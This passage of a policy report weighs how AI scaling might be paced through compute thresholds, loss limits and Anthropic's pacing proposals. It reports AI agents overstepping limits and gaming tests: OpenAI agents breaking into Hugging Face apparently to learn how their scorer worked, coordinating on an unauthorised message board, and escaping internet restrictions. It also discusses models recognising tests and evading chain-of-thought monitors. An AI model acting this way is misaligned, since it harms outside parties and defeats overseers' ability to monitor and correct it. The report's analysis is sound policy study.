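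About half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised amount of compute and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Tech Brew relays a 2026 New Yorker report that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI later said it had promised the compute to safety work in general, not to this team, but outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise.

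If a laboratory moved a fifth of the chips from its largest training run to safety research, the run's reducible loss would rise by about 4% under the refitted scaling law, setting the laboratory back about seven weeks. Taking a fifth of the chips from experiments as well would slow its other research by an unknown amount. Seven weeks matters when rivals are only a few months apart, but the delay happens only once. It should also bother a sceptic of scaling less than an enthusiast, because if returns have flattened, a smaller run gives up very little.

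OpenAI has since accepted a similar percentage of extra compute for a different purpose. In August 2026, it said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The extra compute is for monitoring the models OpenAI already has, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research into controlling more capable ones.

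## The risks each view points to, and proposals to limit scaling

The usual argument for outside limits is that OpenAI can decide for itself how much compute to use for monitoring, but most of the people a failure could harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The right limits depend partly on whether scaling keeps working. If it does, the main danger is that models will gain abilities faster than anyone can check them. If returns flatten, more of the danger comes from companies that run short of money and from capable models that are cheap to copy.

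### If returns continue

A lab can predict its next model's loss fairly well, but not what the model will be able to do. Pachocki expects new abilities soon and, according to Free Press Journal, concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A company might therefore discover a dangerous ability only after training, when thieves could steal the model and staff might already be using it.

Safety tests are also getting less informative. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities fall below some dangerous level, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that they are running out of tests that can show this. On the exam benchmark MMLU, for example, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to Understanding AI, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Scores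 near the top of such a test don't show whether a model is slightly better than its predecessor or far better.

Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of the effect people fear. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

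Larger models don't seem to behave worse in general. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four recent models of increasing size. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that the larger models' greater awareness of being tested complicates this result.

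Better average behaviour doesn't rule out a serious failure, as OpenAI found in July 2026. While being tested on their hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. OpenAI says it didn't trace the attack to its agents until 20 July.

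That delay is strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had fallen behind its models. The incident is weaker evidence about the role of model size, because reinforcement learning rewards a higher score and so can teach even a small model to interfere with the scorer. However, a less capable model probably couldn't have broken into another company.

OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had an unreleased model with its lowest loss yet, so the pauses don't seem to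 have slowed its progress much.

Competition makes longer pauses harder. A lab with a three-month lead gives up half of it by adding six weeks of safety work. Amodei proposes competing on safety as well, by adopting good practices that rivals then copy to attract staff and customers. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes works, but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to compete this way, which encourages everyone else to race too. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace.

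Continued returns from scaling would also concentrate power, because the cost of the largest training run is growing about 3.6-fold a year and few companies can keep up. Those companies can gain a further advantage by using their models internally before release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Rules that delay releases for testing could therefore widen the gap between the leading labs and the rest of society unless they also cover internal use.

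### If returns flatten

If new models stopped earning enough to cover the labs' long-term contracts, shareholders and lenders would lose money first, and then the chipmakers and cloud companies that help finance the labs might too.

A lab close to bankruptcy would be a safety problem as well as a financial one. It might cut its tests short, dismiss researchers who bring in no revenue, or sell its models to whoever would pay. This is speculation, since no frontier lab has failed yet, but safety work is already under pressure. Tech Trenches quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips even while the company was growing fast, so flat returns would add to an existing pressure.

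Investors may be more patient than this suggests. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day Amodei announced a training delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, and the delay was only about six weeks.

The spread of capability could be a bigger problem. At the rate MIRI estimated for catching up, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take between 3 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, far below any legal threshold. Abilities spread like this even when returns to scaling are good, but the leading labs then have much better models to defend against those trained with less compute. According to Zvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes to keep well-behaved AI systems ahead of dangerous ones in this way. The leading labs' advantage would shrink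 if returns flattened.

### Electricity, emissions and local costs

Data centres harm the environment whether or not scaling works. One that draws a gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. Gas plants supplying all of that would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at roughly 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity. OpenAI would use about a quarter as much in a year if it ran 12 gigawatts of data centres around the clock.

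The largest training runs account for little of this. A month-long run on 100,000 H100 chips, which draw roughly 150 megawatts with cooling, uses about 0.11 terawatt-hours. Limiting training runs would therefore do little for the climate unless companies also built fewer data centres, because they could use the same chips for experiments or to serve customers.

People who live near a data centre are directly affected by noise, demand for water and higher electricity bills. In 2025 the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, threatened to sue xAI over pollution from the gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. If scaling keeps improving models, the public may get new medicines or cheaper services in return. If the improvements level off, residents could be left paying for power lines and power plants that the data centres no longer need.

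### Compute thresholds

Most existing limits concern training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26 FLOP.

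Companies can still train larger models under these laws, which use compute to identify the models or developers that need closer attention. Compute suits that purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the EU nor the White House explained why it had chosen its threshold over a higher or lower one. When she wrote, no model in use exceeded 10^26 FLOP, although models far below that level already produced toxic text and leaked private data. She also thinks the rules are too vague about how to count operations, which makes them easy to evade.

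Later events support her main criticism. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and IT之家 reports that many took much less. If those figures include all of their training, a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below the American threshold. Anthropic would remain subject to California's law if any of its models exceeded that threshold.

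A fixed threshold also becomes a worse measure of capability as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2026 can match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth in hardware causes the opposite problem. The 100,000-chip system that Nesov describes can perform 10^25 operations in about three days, so the EU's threshold will eventually cover many models that are far behind the frontier.

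Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that these laws largely assume that models improve through larger pretraining runs, and argues that the shift to reasoning at inference time undermines them. California's law counts reinforcement learning (RL) toward the compute total, but a small amount of RL can make a model much more capable. A developer could pretrain a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, add RL in the same proportion as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero (3.75%), and still finish just below the EU's threshold.

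The total excludes the compute customers use afterwards, though a model may solve problems in a thousand attempts that it can't solve in one. This later compute also makes limits on measured ability less reliable. METR (2026) notes that a score at a fixed level of spending becomes less useful if the score keeps rising at high levels of spending. A regulator that spends $100 on each test could therefore pass a model that is dangerous when someone spends $100,000 running it.

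Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. A percentage would keep up with progress, but it ranks models without measuring how dangerous they are. If 200 models came out in a year and 50 could help with a serious cyberattack, a rule covering the top 5% would miss at least 40 of them. The performance measures in her index would matter more, but they depend on tests that are getting less reliable.

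### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

A limit on pretraining loss would automatically account for better methods, because loss falls when methods improve as well as when training runs grow. Zvi quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who isn't sure loss is the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

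Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit on scaling, based on loss and other measurements, and state what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it, with further limits to follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects AI to help with this work, but not fast enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

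PYMNTS notes that he did not name a first limit or a date. If the limit were 0.70, OpenAI would reach it around February 2027 at its 2026 pace. Microsoft, starting from MAI-2, would need about nine months at the same pace. The leader would have to stop while its rivals caught up. This would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also make leaders reluctant to agree.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, backed OpenAI's openness about its losses, promised to share Microsoft's own progress and called for better coordination on pacing, but he didn't commit the company to stop at any particular loss. Altman has linked the idea of common limits to the White House accord of September 2026, in which labs agreed to set safety standards.

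### Objections to a limit on loss

The most practical objection is that labs test their models on different data with different tokenizers. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test. Ivanov did much the same for open-weight models, which he could download, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to let an auditor run the test on their private models. The auditor would also have to keep the test text secret so that nobody could train on it.

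Manipulation is harder to prevent. Under a limit, companies would want their loss to look worse than it is, the opposite of their incentive on ordinary benchmarks. They could train a model to predict several tokens at once, switch to an unusual tokenizer, or add data that raises the measured loss without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch crude cheating, but concede that it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

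Another objection is that companies would turn to reinforcement learning, which a loss limit doesn't cover. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but IT之家 reports that they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scores 137 on that index, and allowed o3, which scores 149.

Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful, since developers could add limits on other kinds of progress later. But Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could make companies rely even more on RL, and that flawed training tasks can teach agents to chase scores. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents seem to have been trying to learn how their test worked, looks like an example of that failure. So a loss limit could increase the danger from agents that misuse the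 abilities they have, even as it reduces the danger from unforeseen abilities.

Ivanov estimates that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this might even be the right amount of slowing. The estimate comes from open-weight models and, as he acknowledges, may not apply to the leading labs. Under a cap, those labs would move people and chips into post-training. They might then progress faster than he estimates, or more slowly if they exhaust what an old base model can learn.

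Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods during the pause and save them for later. At recent growth rates, the first run after a one-year limit would have about 15 times the effective compute of the last run before it. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, that would remove about 38% of the reducible loss in a single step. Safety researchers would get an extra year to prepare, but they would have no intermediate models to study, from which they might have learned what to expect. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them immediately.

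Larsen and colleagues think the limit would still help. Almost every way of slowing AI lets something build up, they argue, and the delay is worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time did good. They would much prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which would address the problem directly, but it is far easier for an auditor to measure a model's loss than to find out which ideas a company's researchers have tested.

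### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he doesn't think a limit on it would be enough. By IT之家's account, he would combine several other measures:

- capability benchmarks that models take after all their training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
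- measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor

Anthropic had already begun to publish related figures in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

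Kaplan's list deals with the main weakness of a loss limit, because o3 would score higher than GPT-4.5 on any sensible test of finished models. But a lab can use scaling laws to estimate a planned model's loss and cancel the run if it would cross the limit, whereas it can test a model's abilities only after training. Finished models may also recognise the tests, and their scores depend on how much the tester spends. Combining a loss limit before training with ability tests afterwards would make up for some of the weaknesses of each, and Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" could include both.

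The two companies disagree less about monitoring. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to. He still expects monitors to catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if the monitors' abilities grow in proportion to those of the models they watch.

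### Amodei's pacing plan

In his first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Amodei argued that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He followed it in November with a second part (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers and governments act.

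He wants Congress to require risk assessments before companies train powerful models or use them internally. The government could block models that fail independent tests, and outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to each lab. Companies would have to meet higher safety standards before building more capable systems, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. He would let states pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

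The waiting period is the most original part. It limits how many generations of models can be built in a year, rather than their loss or compute. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait allows six. The rule would slow leading labs only a little today, because they already take months to produce a new frontier model and could keep using the previous one as an assistant during the wait. It would matter much more if AI could build its own successor in a few weeks, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would allow 26 generations a year, too many to provide much protection in that case.

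Anthropic exempts alignment and security work from its own wait, and it decides for itself which projects qualify. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify the company's training delay either, because only Anthropic knew the original date. But the prospectus had mentioned the delay in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

Zvi supports most of the plan but doubts that anyone could enforce it. A company that didn't take risk assessments seriously could easily write one that satisfied the law, and he says Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually follows. Labs have given outside evaluators less access than they promised because they want to protect trade secrets. The waiting period would be fairly easy to write into law, but inspectors would need detailed records of how each company's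 staff used its newest models.

### Slowing down because scaling works

Pachocki, Amodei, and Larsen and his colleagues all want a slower pace because they expect fast progress to continue. People who think returns from scaling have flattened have less reason to want limits on it, but also less reason to oppose them, since society would lose little from smaller training runs.

Amodei stops short of proposing a full halt. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Zvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country, since the answer would show how much of his objection rests on China. Zvi thinks not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids handing control to AI without being at least as bad in some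 other way. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Barak, whose position is between these, wants people to keep control through better monitoring. He thinks this requires a cap on the rate of progress but doesn't know a good way to set one.

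ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones. If American labs progressed at half speed and Chinese labs kept their current pace, that lead would disappear in 12 to 14 months. But ChinaTalk doesn't expect Chinese labs to keep their pace, because much of it comes from training on the output of American models and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

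Losing half their compute would also set American labs back only about three months at recent growth rates, though running fewer experiments would slow their research further. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably restrict its labs' compute or their use of AI in research without losing its lead. That is plausible for a slowdown of several months, but a much longer one would probably require China to slow down too.
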